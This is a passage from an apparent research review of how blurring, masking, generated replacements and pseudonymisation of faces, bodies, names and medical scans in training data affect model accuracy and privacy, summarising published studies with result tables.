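| Grey mask | 127, 127, 127, 127, 127, 127 |
| Realistic replacement (one possible result) | 190, 70, 60, 185, 195, 190 |

Blurring makes the eye fainter but leaves it in the right place. Pixelation replaces each pixel with the average of its block. Blocks of three make the eye disappear, whereas blocks of two would have left this row unchanged. A mask removes everything, while realistic replacement fills the region with generated pixels, which Hukkelås and Lindseth produced with the software DeepPrivacy2.

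The strength of a blur also matters. Hukkelås and Lindseth blurred everyone with the same filter, with a standard deviation of 7 pixels. That removes the features of a distant face but leaves the main features of a face several hundred pixels wide. Yang and colleagues softened the edges of their blur so that the altered region has no sharp border.

### Recognising objects

Only three of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in Yang and colleagues' 2021 study are kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Other people appear in the images only incidentally. The average losses in the study's matched test were small, but they varied somewhat between networks. Blurring faces lowered individual networks' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points, and covering faces with a grey patch lowered it by 0.6 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.9.

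The losses varied much more between categories. Yang and colleagues grouped the categories by the average share of the picture that was blurred. Top-five accuracy fell by 0.3 points in categories where that share was below 1%, and by 4.0 points where it was at least 8%.

The score fell most for categories of objects worn or held at the face, by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. In these categories, faces covered 25% to 31% of the object's area, so blurring the face also blurred part of the object.

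A large drop in a single category isn't always a real loss, however. With faces blurred, accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.0% on Eskimo dogs but rose from 46.3% to 63.2% on Siberian huskies, although few of these pictures contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the networks choose between them almost arbitrarily, and those trained on blurred pictures happened to label more of the dogs as huskies. The top-five scores for both breeds changed by less than half a point.

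Many developers use ImageNet only for pretraining, so Yang and colleagues also adapted their networks to four other tasks. Blurring the ImageNet faces made no clear difference to recognising objects, recognising scenes or finding objects in photographs. This was true even for finding people, where average precision was 84.4 after pretraining on raw pictures and 84.8 after pretraining on blurred ones.

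The fourth task was to describe faces, for example whether someone was smiling or wearing glasses. One network's score fell from 55.5 to 50.7, another's rose from 42.8 to 50.9, and several others changed little. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned only general visual features from ImageNet and learned about faces from the new task, whose pictures were unaltered.

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, used a much larger training set of 2.1 billion image-text pairs. They trained MetaCLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, from scratch and repeated the training with each of four face treatments. They tested every version on unaltered pictures from four datasets. The model had to pick the right category name without any training on those datasets. The table shows each version's accuracy in per cent.

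| Treatment of faces in training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 92.1 | 72.8 | 35.5 |
| Blur | 64.4 | 91.0 | 70.6 | 39.0 |
| Whole face in its average colour | 64.8 | 92.9 | 72.7 | 35.5 |
| 4 × 4 blocks plus random noise | 64.7 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 37.3 |
| Black box | 64.4 | 91.7 | 72.0 | 32.9 |

The loss on ImageNet is at most half a point. The other columns are harder to interpret. Blurring faces is very unlikely to improve the recognition of traffic signs, so the 3.5-point gain in the last column probably reflects chance differences between training runs. If so, the 2.1-point loss from blurring on CIFAR-100 may also be due to chance. The researchers report no margins of error and describe the effect of all four treatments as negligible.

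Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet alone. It reached 75.9% accuracy with raw pictures and lost 0.9 points with blurred faces, 0.8 with black boxes and 0.5 with either form of pixelation. These losses are about as small as those in the 2021 study. They conclude that blurring preserves the most accuracy of the four treatments, but on ImageNet it caused the largest loss.

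### Finding people whose faces are altered

Hukkelås and Lindseth's 2023 study tested tasks in which people matter more. In the street scenes of Cityscapes and BDD100K, the task was to outline each person and vehicle. In COCO's everyday photographs, it was to draw a box around each person and locate keypoints such as the eyes, shoulders and knees. All tests used raw images. Each score in the table is the mean average precision for people over three training runs, with a standard error of at most 0.3.

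| Treatment in training | Cityscapes, outlines | BDD100K, outlines | COCO, boxes | COCO, keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 32.0 | 55.7 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Faces masked | 34.9 | 31.4 | 49.9 | 52.0 |
| Faces generated | 35.0 | 31.6 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 4.4 |
| Bodies masked | 0.7 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| Bodies generated | 20.3 | 12.8 | 24.0 | 15.6 |

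Altering faces made little difference in the street scenes, but blurring them lowered keypoint scores on COCO by 11.7 points. This is probably mainly because the street scenes contain few visible faces. The face detector found a face for 64% of the people in COCO, compared with 25% in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K. Pedestrians are often far from the camera or facing away from it, while people in everyday photographs tend to look into it.

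The difference between the tasks explains less. The keypoint network's score for drawing boxes also fell on COCO, so its problem was not just that it could no longer learn where the eyes and nose are. Hukkelås and Lindseth also trained a network to outline objects in COCO, the same task as in the street scenes. Masking faces lowered that network's box score by 6.7% of its original value, compared with 10.4% for the keypoint network. The altered patch probably acted as a false cue for both networks.

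Generated faces avoided about three quarters of the loss in finding people and three fifths of the loss in locating keypoints. Part of the remaining loss came from mismatched labels, because the generator had no information about where the original eyes and nose had been and often placed them slightly away from the positions marked in the training data. The generator also produced faces of only 128 × 128 pixels, and enlarging them for close-ups left visible flaws. Using a sharper generator for the 14,688 largest faces raised the keypoint score only from 60.6 to 60.8.

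Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data*, report similar results with a newer generator guided by an estimate of each head's position. They ran a keypoint network trained on raw images and measured how closely its predictions on altered images matched those on the originals. On their own recordings, agreement was 54.1 with blurred heads and 79.6 with generated ones. On a public driving dataset, it was 39.9 with blurred heads and 68.3 with generated ones. Because the network was not retrained, these figures do not measure the accuracy lost by training on anonymised images, but they show that generated heads preserve more of what such a network relies on than blurred ones.

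### Newer detectors

Hukkelås and Lindseth used only one family of networks and warned that others might respond differently. Several later studies have tested other designs on street scenes, and their results agree with the earlier ones. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), a paper on driving data, reports training two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv7, on raw images, blurred images and images with realistic replacements. On raw test images, neither kind of anonymisation caused a statistically significant loss for vehicles, pedestrians, or bicycles and similar road users.

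The 2025 roadside study *R-LiViT* also found no clear loss for vehicles. It tested detectors including YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. RT-DETR scored 33.16 on vehicles after training on raw images and 33.13 after training on anonymised ones. These images were an easy case because the camera stood 4.5 metres above the ground, most road users were far away, and 59% of the labelled objects were small by the usual standard. The blur covered 5,122 faces, number plates and other details, most of them only a few pixels across.

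For everyday photographs, the newer results conflict. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained a network to find and outline objects in COCO. Its average precision for boxes fell from 38.6 to 37.7 when faces were blurred and to 38.0 when each face was filled with a single average colour. These scores are averages over all kinds of objects, so the loss on people could be larger. But the losses were also small in a second task that involved only people, in which the network matched each pixel of a body to a point on a standard human figure. The main score fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blur and to 61.0 with black boxes, and the score for finding the people fell by only about a point. In Hukkelås and Lindseth's study, however, blurring lowered the score for finding people in the same collection of photographs by 5.4 points.

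A difference in testing could explain the gap. Hukkelås and Lindseth tested on raw images. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not say whether their COCO test images were blurred. If the images were blurred like the training images, the test would have hidden any false cue the model learned from the blur. The two studies also used different face detectors and blur strengths.

Lee and colleagues' 2024 study tested YOLO and RT-DETR on raw COCO images. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that masking and distorting people and vehicles lowered the scores more than blurring or pixelating them. Newer designs therefore still seem to lose accuracy from anonymisation, even though anonymising distant faces in traffic affects them little.

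### Altering the whole body

Altering whole bodies is far more damaging, and replacing them with realistic generated ones prevents only part of the loss. Networks trained on images with generated bodies still lost 14.7 points on Cityscapes and 19.2 on BDD100K.

Hukkelås and Lindseth give three reasons for the remaining loss. First, the generator needs an estimate of each person's pose, and the pose-estimation software found keypoints for 95.8% of the people in Cityscapes but only 85.5% in BDD100K. Second, some of the generated bodies are unconvincing, with distorted limbs or clothes. Third, the generator works on a small section cut out of the picture, so it may draw a brightly lit person in a dark street. Adjusting each body's brightness and colours to match the original person raised the score on Cityscapes from 20.3 to as much as 21.5.

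Small figures are particularly difficult because the generator draws bodies at 288 × 160 pixels, and shrinking them to the size of a distant pedestrian can produce flaws. When the researchers left everyone smaller than about 32 × 32 pixels unaltered, the score rose from 12.8 to 19.9 on BDD100K and from 20.3 to 23.4 on Cityscapes. Part of this gain must come from training on those raw examples, so the gain overstates how much a better generator could achieve. Leaving distant people unaltered may be acceptable if nobody could recognise them, although their clothing or location might still identify them.

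The generator can also be set to produce either a wide variety of people, some of them badly drawn, or fewer kinds of people of better quality. On Cityscapes, the setting with the greatest variety scored 18.6. A setting that favoured quality but kept several distinct types of people scored 20.3, and one that pulled all bodies towards a single average scored 19.7. A detector trained on too narrow a range of bodies could become worse at finding people who look different, and an average score might not reveal this.

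Some later results are more encouraging. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) replaced people in part of COCO with bodies from a newer type of generator, trained YOLOv8 to detect people, and found no loss on real images. In a test of a network that labels each pixel, masking lowered one score by 99% and pixelation lowered it by 70%, but blurring raised it by 7%. That gain conflicts with the collapse that Hukkelås and Lindseth measured. A light blur that leaves people's outlines and colours visible might explain the difference, but the result is too surprising to rely on until someone repeats the test.

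Hukkelås and Lindseth trained versions of one network design with 50, 101 and 152 layers on generated faces. The deeper versions lost a larger share of their score on COCO, but there was no clear pattern with generated bodies in Cityscapes. A developer therefore cannot count on a bigger network to make up for the damage.

### Objects that people carry or ride

Many models trained on street scenes don't need to detect people, such as those that count buses or find damaged road surfaces. Hukkelås and Lindseth retrained their network on Cityscapes without the category "person". Altering whole bodies did not affect scores for cars, buses, trucks, trains or motorcycles, but it lowered them for bicycles and for riders, which are a separate category in Cityscapes. The researchers attribute this to overlap, since a pedestrian's altered body can cover part of a bicycle.

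In *Beyond Anonymization*, Ertan, Sahu and colleagues (2025) erased people from COCO's training pictures. Software outlined each person, and a generator filled the gap with background. They then ran a detector on the objects that had overlapped with a person and deleted the labels of those it could not recognise. Erasing people leaves no blurred patch for a network to mistake for a person, but it can also erase whatever the person was holding.

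The table shows the average precision of RT-DETRv2, a newer version of the detector used in the roadside study, on unaltered test images. The last column shows the result when the researchers instead deleted every picture containing a person, which was 54% of the training set.

| Object | Raw training data | People erased | Pictures with people deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 75.2 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
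| Bus | 72.2 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Car | 48.3 | 47.1 | 41.0 |
| Motorcycle | 53.1 | 42.1 | 28.5 |
| Bicycle | 34.9 | 30.3 | 21.5 |
| Remote control | 39.7 | 21.4 | 16.2 |
| Backpack | 19.6 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Handbag | 19.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Overall | 48.0 | 42.0 | 35.6 |

Erasing people lowered the scores for large vehicles by less than two points, but cut those for handbags and backpacks by more than two thirds. The score for motorcycles fell by 11 points here but did not fall in Hukkelås and Lindseth's test, probably because they left riders as they were, while Ertan and colleagues erased everyone the software found, including motorcycle riders.

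The average loss of six points would have been larger if the erasing had worked perfectly. A detector still found about a fifth of the people in images treated with the generator used for the table. Another generator gave a better overall score, 44.1, but removed only 59% of the people. Widening the erased area by ten pixels around each person raised the share removed by the first generator from 80% to 89% and lowered the overall score from 42.0 to 41.0. Some of the differences in accuracy between anonymisation programs may therefore come from how many people they miss.

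### How much protection does obfuscation buy?

*Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that ordinary neural networks can recognise obfuscated faces that people cannot. The attack requires labelled photographs of everyone who might be in the obfuscated picture, which a social network would have. The attacker obfuscates these photographs in the same way, trains a neural network to identify the person in each one, and runs it on the unknown picture.

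McPherson and colleagues tested a neural network on photographs of 530 celebrities, pixelated in blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Its first guess was right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for the same kind of network on unaltered faces and 0.19% for random guessing. On images of 40 people blurred with YouTube's face blur, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The researchers could not identify the blurred faces by eye. They used simple networks and expected more advanced ones to do better.

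Newer work confirms that light blurring gives weak privacy protection. Buettner and colleagues tried to match lightly blurred faces from driving videos with the original pictures, and found the right original for 49.8% of faces in one dataset and 57.0% in the other. The test is a good check of whether blur removes identifying details, but it overstates the risk from someone who has only other photographs of the same people, because the collection being searched included the original frames.

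Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can also partly undo a blur. In the row of six pixels above, each blurred value is a mixture of the original ones, so anyone who knows the mixing rule has six equations for six unknown values and can solve them. Real software rounds the results, which makes an exact solution impossible. The researchers therefore start with random pixels. They apply the same blur, compare the result with the blurred picture, and adjust the pixels to reduce the difference, repeating these steps thousands of times.

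For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the attack on house numbers and licence plates rather than faces. A digit-reading program correctly read 94% of clear house numbers, 57% of blurred ones, and 84% of blurred ones after the attack. The blur was as strong, relative to image size, as the one Yang and colleagues applied to faces in ImageNet. A stronger blur reduced accuracy after the attack to 55%. On licence plates, the attack raised the share of characters read correctly from 35% to 88%. The attack requires the exact blurring software and settings, which some organisations publish with their data.

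The attack did not work on pixelated images, because many different originals have the same block averages. The reading program's accuracy on digits reduced to 4 × 4 blocks was 26% both before and after the attack. Networks trained on pixelated digits did better, as McPherson and colleagues' networks did on faces. They read 55% of house numbers in 4 × 4 blocks but only 24% in 2 × 2 blocks. The number of blocks therefore matters more than whether the image is pixelated or blurred. McPherson and colleagues' 16-pixel blocks still left each celebrity's face with 14 × 14 blocks.

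In object recognition, stronger protection does not necessarily reduce accuracy more. Painting the whole face in its average colour hides nearly everything about it, but in Mahloujifar and colleagues' test on ImageNet it reduced accuracy less than blur did. In their test with body surfaces, it reduced accuracy by half a point more than blur. An organisation that trains models to recognise objects therefore has little reason to choose a light blur over a treatment that hides the whole face.

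Even when a face is completely hidden, the clothing and build that helped Dietlmeier and colleagues' models match people across cameras remain visible. Replacing a face with a realistic synthetic one doesn't guarantee anonymity either. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 test by Stenger and colleagues in which faces replaced by DeepPrivacy2 were 22 times as likely to be re-identified as in a random search, while masking protected people best.

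Anonymisation software also misses faces. Yang and colleagues checked 500 pictures from ten categories with many people and found that an automatic detector had missed 43 faces. Human workers reduced the number to 19. In Buettner and colleagues' driving videos, EgoBlur covered only 43% of faces at its default setting, while their own program covered 97%. A missed face stays unaltered in the training data, which exposes that person and makes the measured accuracy loss smaller than it would be if the software had found every face.

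## Measured losses on text with names and identifiers removed

Replacing names and other identifiers in training text usually lowers a language model's accuracy by about a percentage point or less. Identifiers make up little of most texts, and the correct answer rarely depends on them. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) estimates that identifiers make up 1.6% of the text in one Swedish hospital's patient records. Losses are much larger when the model's task is to find identifiers or use them in its answers.

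### One sentence under four treatments

Software that hides identifiers in text first has to detect them. It can then treat them in one of four ways. The table shows each applied to an invented sentence from a patient's record.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Carla Lund fell ill in Cusco, so Dr Moss sent Lund to Lima. |
| Deletion | fell ill in, so Dr sent to. |
| Generic mask | XXX fell ill in XXX, so Dr XXX sent XXX to XXX. |
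| Type label | [NAME] fell ill in [PLACE], so Dr [NAME] sent [NAME] to [PLACE]. |
| Realistic replacement | Julia Ortiz fell ill in Piura, so Dr Vega sent Ortiz to Tacna. |

Deleting identifiers damages the grammar, leaving verbs without subjects and prepositions without objects. A generic mask marks each gap but doesn't show whether it held a person or a place. Type labels such as NAME restore that distinction, but neither masks nor plain labels show when two mentions refer to the same person. Software can preserve that link by numbering the labels, so that every mention of Carla, for example, becomes NAME-1, or by giving her the same invented name throughout.

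Realistic replacement can keep both the grammar and the links, but it loses facts tied to a name. Cusco is about 3,400 metres above sea level and Lima is on the coast, so a model that has learned this could guess that Carla had altitude sickness. Replacing Cusco with Piura, which is close to sea level, removes that hint. A narrower label such as [MOUNTAIN CITY] would keep the hint but also reveal more about Carla.

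### When the detector is wrong

Besides missing names, which leaves people exposed, a detector can damage the training text by marking harmless words as names. Diseases named after people are an obvious risk, since "Parkinson's disease" can become "[NAME]'s disease" or "Nilsson's disease".

Good detectors rarely mistake clinical terms for identifiers. Vakili and colleagues describe a 2020 study of Swedish patient records by Berg and colleagues, in which removing identifiers affected only 1% of clinical terms. The worst overlaps were between names of people or health-care units and terms for drugs, body parts, disorders and findings. Berg and colleagues also trained models to find clinical terms in text treated in different ways. Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes lowered the scores least, and removing every sentence that contained an identifier lowered them most.

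Removing every sentence that contains an identifier discards far more text than removing only the identifiers. In discharge summaries, almost 20% of sentences contain at least one identifier, according to *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data* (2022). Removing a sentence such as "Carla, 52, has diabetes" would also remove the diagnosis.

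General-purpose detectors can do much worse. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source detector, on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. Only 69% of the passages Presidio labelled as people, and 13% of those it labelled as dates, were personal details. It often mislabelled medication quantities as dates, so removing everything it labelled would leave fewer doses in the training data.

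Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, describe a school science test question about solar eclipses. Their detector treated "Earth" and "Sun" as places and replaced both, and a language model then got the question wrong. In a medical exam question, the detector hid three of the four possible answers.

### Clinical models trained on pseudonymised records

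BERT, a language model released in 2018, learns during pretraining by filling in hidden words. Developers then usually fine-tune it, or train it further on examples of a particular task. Vakili and colleagues tested the effect of pseudonymising the text used in both steps.

The experiments used two versions of a Swedish BERT model pretrained on general text. Both had further pretraining on 2.8 billion words of records from Karolinska University Hospital, one on the raw records and the other on the same records with identifying details replaced by realistic substitutes. The software replaced names with others of the same gender, moved dates by a week or two and usually swapped places for others in the same county.

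The researchers fine-tuned both versions for five tasks, using the raw text and two pseudonymised copies, one made with a slightly weaker detector than the other. They trained each combination ten times, holding out a different tenth of the data for testing each time, which produced 300 models. All tests were matched. The table shows the mean F1 in per cent.

| Task | Raw throughout | Only fine-tuning text pseudonymised, stronger detector | Both pseudonymised, weaker detector | Both pseudonymised, stronger detector |
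|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find each diagnosis and label how certain it is | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 69.5 |
| Find diagnoses, findings, body parts and drugs | 85.1 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 85.3 |
| Assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries | 82.1 | 81.4 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
| Judge the certainty of diagnoses in a whole document | 72.9 | 72.6 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| Recognise diagnoses caused by a drug | 18.6 | 18.8 | 19.8 | 20.5 |

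Pseudonymising both kinds of text changed the scores by between −2.3 and +1.9 points, and no loss was statistically significant. Pseudonymising only the fine-tuning text with the weaker detector gave the largest loss in the study, a significant 4.7 points on the first task. With the stronger detector, the loss was 1.8 points and not significant. This fits the idea that false alarms damage training text. However, the study included 150 comparisons, so a few differences will have been significant by chance.

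The model pretrained on pseudonymised records did slightly better overall than the one pretrained on raw records, but with only one model of each kind, the difference may be due to chance. The last task is weak evidence of accuracy loss, because an F1 of about 19% leaves very little room for a drop.

Two features of the study probably kept the losses small. The original Swedish model was trained on unaltered general text, so it had already been exposed to real names and places. The test data also matched the training data, so the results exclude any loss from a mismatch between the two.

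### Nine tasks outside medicine

Lothritz, Lebichot and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Text De-Identification on Downstream NLP Tasks*, found similarly small losses on other kinds of text. Their nine tasks included detecting fake news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting a bank's customer emails by subject. They altered only people's names, which appeared in 41% to 94% of the texts, depending on the task. They fine-tuned BERT and ERNIE, a similar model, on the raw text and six altered versions, and used matched tests.

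The table shows the losses in points, with gains as negative numbers. The averages are rough because the tasks use different scores. The grammar task, one of the nine, is to judge whether an English sentence is well formed.

| Treatment of names | BERT, average | ERNIE, average | BERT, grammar task | ERNIE, grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for every name | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
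| Numbered labels, not tied to people | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −2.4 |
| One numbered label per person | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 | −3.7 |
| Deletion | 1.1 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 13.4 |
| New random name at each mention | 1.0 | −0.4 | 6.0 | −2.1 |
| One random name per person | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

Deleting names seriously hurt performance only on the grammar task, where it makes some of the labels false. For example, deleting "Mary" from "Mary laughed" leaves "laughed" labelled as a correct sentence. Replacing names with placeholders or other names mostly avoids this problem.

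Lothritz and colleagues recommend random names because these came first when they ranked the treatments on each task and added up the ranks, but the margins were narrow. For BERT, one random name per person scored 28 ranking points, compared with 27 for using the same label for every name. ERNIE's average gain from random names depends on a reasoning task with only 146 test examples, and becomes a loss of 0.2 points without it. *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (2022) compared seven treatments on five clinical tasks and found none that was best for all of them.

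Lothritz and colleagues also gave altered text to models trained on raw text. BERT's score for detecting bias in news fell from 65.3% to between 54.6% and 60.9%, depending on the type of alteration. Models trained on text altered in the same way scored between 64.7% and 68.3%. Training on altered text didn't help on every task, and the models trained on raw text mostly did better at recognising paraphrases. The researchers still advise treating names the same way in training and in use.

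### When the identifier is the target

To remove identifiers from medical records, hospitals train software to find them. The training examples must contain labelled identifiers, which makes them risky to share. Hospitals can replace the identifiers with invented ones to reduce this risk, but software trained on the altered records can perform much worse.

*Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification* (Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2010) tested this on the records of more than 500 patients of an American hospital. The table shows the F1 for finding identifiers, in per cent.

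| Training records | Tested on raw records | Tested on pseudonymised records |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 96.0 | 86.2 |
| Pseudonymised | 72.8 | 98.0 |

On raw records, training on pseudonymised text lowered the score by 23.2 points. The matched test shows a gain of 2.0 points, so the mismatch loss is 25.2 points. A hospital that ran only the matched test would think that pseudonymising had improved its software. (Vakili and colleagues describe the fall as 86.2 to 72.8, but 86.2 is the score for training on raw records and testing on pseudonymised ones.)

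According to Yeniterzi and colleagues, the invented identifiers were too regular. Software trained only on neatly formatted dates and correctly spelled names can miss the abbreviations and misspellings in real notes. The share of words the program labelled correctly fell much less, from 99.0% to 94.2%, because most words are not identifiers and are easy to label.

Vakili and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Berg and colleagues that found a similar effect. Its aim was to let Swedish hospitals share data for training identifier detectors. The better of two methods found 85% of identifiers when trained on real records, but only 50% when trained on pseudonymised ones. Most of the additional identifiers it missed were places, health-care units and full dates.

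Pseudonymising only the pretraining text seems to do less harm. Vakili and colleagues' two detectors were BERT models fine-tuned on the same hand-labelled records. The one pretrained on raw text found all the places and first names in its test, while the one pretrained on pseudonymised text found 89% of the places and 97% of the first names. But the second detector found more of the phone numbers (93% compared with 81%) and health-care units (89% compared with 85%). Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the whole corpus contains only 4,480 labelled identifiers in nine classes.

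Hospitals can also train a joint detector without exchanging records. In Festag and Spreckelsen's *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning for the Detection of Protected Health Information* (2020), five networks each learned from a separate set of records and shared only some of their parameter updates. Their mean F1 was 95.5%, compared with 96.2% for a network trained on all the records together.

### Facts tied to names

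Patient records mostly name private individuals, and a language model should not learn facts about them. Books and web pages also name public figures, cities and companies, and much of what a general-purpose model learns is about them. If a developer deleted all names before pretraining, the model could learn that someone discovered radium but not who. If the developer replaced names with realistic fake ones, the model would learn false facts, such as that Julia Ortiz discovered radium. A filter could keep the names of public figures, but the developer would have to decide who counts as one.

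Results on clinical tasks give little indication of the size of this loss. Deußer and colleagues measured a related effect by hiding names from models trained on raw text. Their figures therefore show how much it helps to have names in a question, not how much is lost by training without them. They replaced names and other details with numbered labels, ran five language models from 2024 on eleven tests, and put the original names back into the answers before scoring them. The table shows scores in per cent for three of the tests.

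| Test | GPT-4o mini, raw | GPT-4o mini, labels | Qwen2.5-72B, raw | Qwen2.5-72B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from retrieved documents | 80 | 32 | 82 | 38 |
| Medical exam questions | 88 | 83 | 87 | 83 |
| Multi-step reasoning about short stories | 70 | 70 | 75 | 73 |

Scores fell sharply on the retrieved documents but barely changed on the stories. The documents contained 79 identifiers on average and the stories 67, so the number of names doesn't explain the drop. In an invented story, a name only has to show who is who, and a numbered label does that just as well. The retrieved documents concern real people and events, and a model probably interprets them partly using information learned in training. They also contained about four times as many different identifiers, which are harder to keep apart. Some of the drop may come from scoring, because models sometimes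 made up labels that the software could not convert back into names.

Deußer and colleagues compared treatments using GPT-4o mini. Plain type labels lowered the score on the stories to 58%, and a single generic mask lowered it to 52%. Both treatments remove the links between mentions of the same entity. Telling the model that the text had been altered did not help.

Replacing names with labels sometimes improved the answers. On a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models scored higher, by up to 8 points. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in these questions trigger false associations the models learned in training.

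They also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, because Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points across all the tests, while the weakest model lost 2.3. Much of this gap comes from differences in the starting scores, as it does with deep and simple models on tables. The losses are about 10% of Qwen's average score and 8% of the weakest model's. Hiding a table's column names similarly prevents a language model from using what it learned about them in training.

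### Scrubbing and rewriting text before fine-tuning

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned language models on medical and legal conversations, once with the personal details in place and once after Presidio had replaced each detail with a label for its type. In some of the conversations, a user asked for help with a task that required personal details, such as writing an email to a doctor.

| Measure | Medical, raw | Medical, scrubbed | Legal, raw | Legal, scrubbed |
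|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (BLEU) | 25.3 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.735 |
| Answers without leftover labels, when personal details were needed | 100% | 64.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. The first three measures changed only slightly, but the last shows a serious fault. In more than a third of the medical cases that called for personal details, the scrubbed model wrote a label such as PERSON instead of the name the user had provided. It had learned from its training examples that letters contain labels. Many of the labels were also of the wrong type, so a law firm could be labelled as a date.

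Realistic replacement should avoid this fault, because the training examples then contain ordinary names. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) describe a program that runs on a company's own computers and prompts a language model to replace every name, number and address with a realistic alternative of the same kind. They tested it on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations, then fine-tuned BERT on the resulting text to predict each conversation's sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1.

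| Method | Identifiers removed | Average error in predicting sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 56% | 0.030 |
| Google's detection service | 65% | 0.032 |
| Deletion of words that BERT finds unlikely | 98% | 0.417 |
| Replacement of those words with BERT's suggestions | 98% | 0.055 |
| Rewriting by GPT-oss, with 20 billion parameters | 99% | 0.029 |
| Rewriting by DeepSeek-r1, with 7 billion parameters | 99% | 0.038 |

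Rewriting and Presidio produced about the same error, but rewriting removed nearly all the identifiers, while Presidio left 44% of them in place. Deletion produced a very large error because it removed many harmless words along with the identifiers.

The study doesn't show how much rewriting reduces accuracy, because Albanese and colleagues did not train a model on the raw conversations. Sentiment is also an easy test, since it hardly depends on names. Each of the six methods left the sentiment category unchanged in at least 99% of the texts. The researchers work for Veritran, a software company, so an independent test on a harder task would be useful.

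### How much identifying information survives

If a detector misses each identifier with a probability of 1%, at least one identifier remains in 18% of letters that contain 20. *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records* reports that 147 of 12,472 identifiers, or 1.2%, remained after one pass of its detector. A second pass reduced the number to 41, most of which were fragments such as a first name.

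In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, published in December 2024, a BERT detector left at least part of a name in 13 of 71 reports that contained one. Experts judged that the remaining fragments identified a person directly in one report and indirectly in two. The other ten contained details such as initials, which would not have identified the person.

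Detection rates also vary by type of identifier. In Furukawa and Oprea's conversations, Presidio found every email address but missed 38% of places. A missed name is harder to spot when the detected names are replaced with realistic ones instead of labels, because a reader cannot tell it from the invented names around it.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) found that models adapted to clinical text mostly leaked the identifiers that appeared most often in the text. A detector that keeps missing the same doctor's name is therefore riskier than one that misses the same number of names at random.

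There is no reliable way to measure how much privacy pseudonymising adds, which Vakili and colleagues consider a significant drawback. Differentially private training of language models, by contrast, comes with a mathematical guarantee.

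## Measured losses on medical scans, speech and brain recordings

A hospital can delete the name from a patient's letter and keep the diagnosis, so models trained on such letters lose little accuracy. In scans, voices and brain recordings, the information that identifies a person is not separate from the information a model needs. The ribs around a diseased lung help to identify the patient, and the pitch of a voice depends on both who is speaking and how they feel. Measured losses range from about one percentage point, for a network that recognises stages of sleep, to 31 points, for one that outlines organs in head scans. Some of the smallest losses come from methods that leave many people recognisable.

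### Why identity cannot be cut out cleanly

An experiment from October 2026 gives an idea of how closely identity is mixed with useful information in chest X-rays. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, trained a network to sort the content of the X-rays into two parts, one for the patient's identity and one for medical findings. The medical part could still be used to tell whether two X-rays came from the same patient, with an AUC of 0.712, and the identity part still contained signs of disease, with an AUC of 0.661. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

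Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, examined the features that a speech recogniser calculates while transcribing. A transcript requires only the words, but a simple classifier using these features identified the right speaker among 40 people 29% of the time, compared with 2.5% by guessing. The features also contained a good deal of information about the speaker's emotions.

An anonymisation program therefore has to remove some useful information or leave some identifying information in the data. The accuracy a model loses depends on which information its task requires.

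### Head scans without faces

An MRI scan of the head includes the surface of the skin, from which software can reconstruct the face. Sahlsten, Wahid and colleagues (2023), in *Segmentation stability of human head and neck cancer medical images*, cite a study in which face recognition identified up to 83% of research participants from their scans. Hospitals can reduce this risk by defacing the scans, which means deleting or altering the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that show the face. Most defacing programs align the scan with a template head, use the template to locate the face and ears, then remove or blur them.

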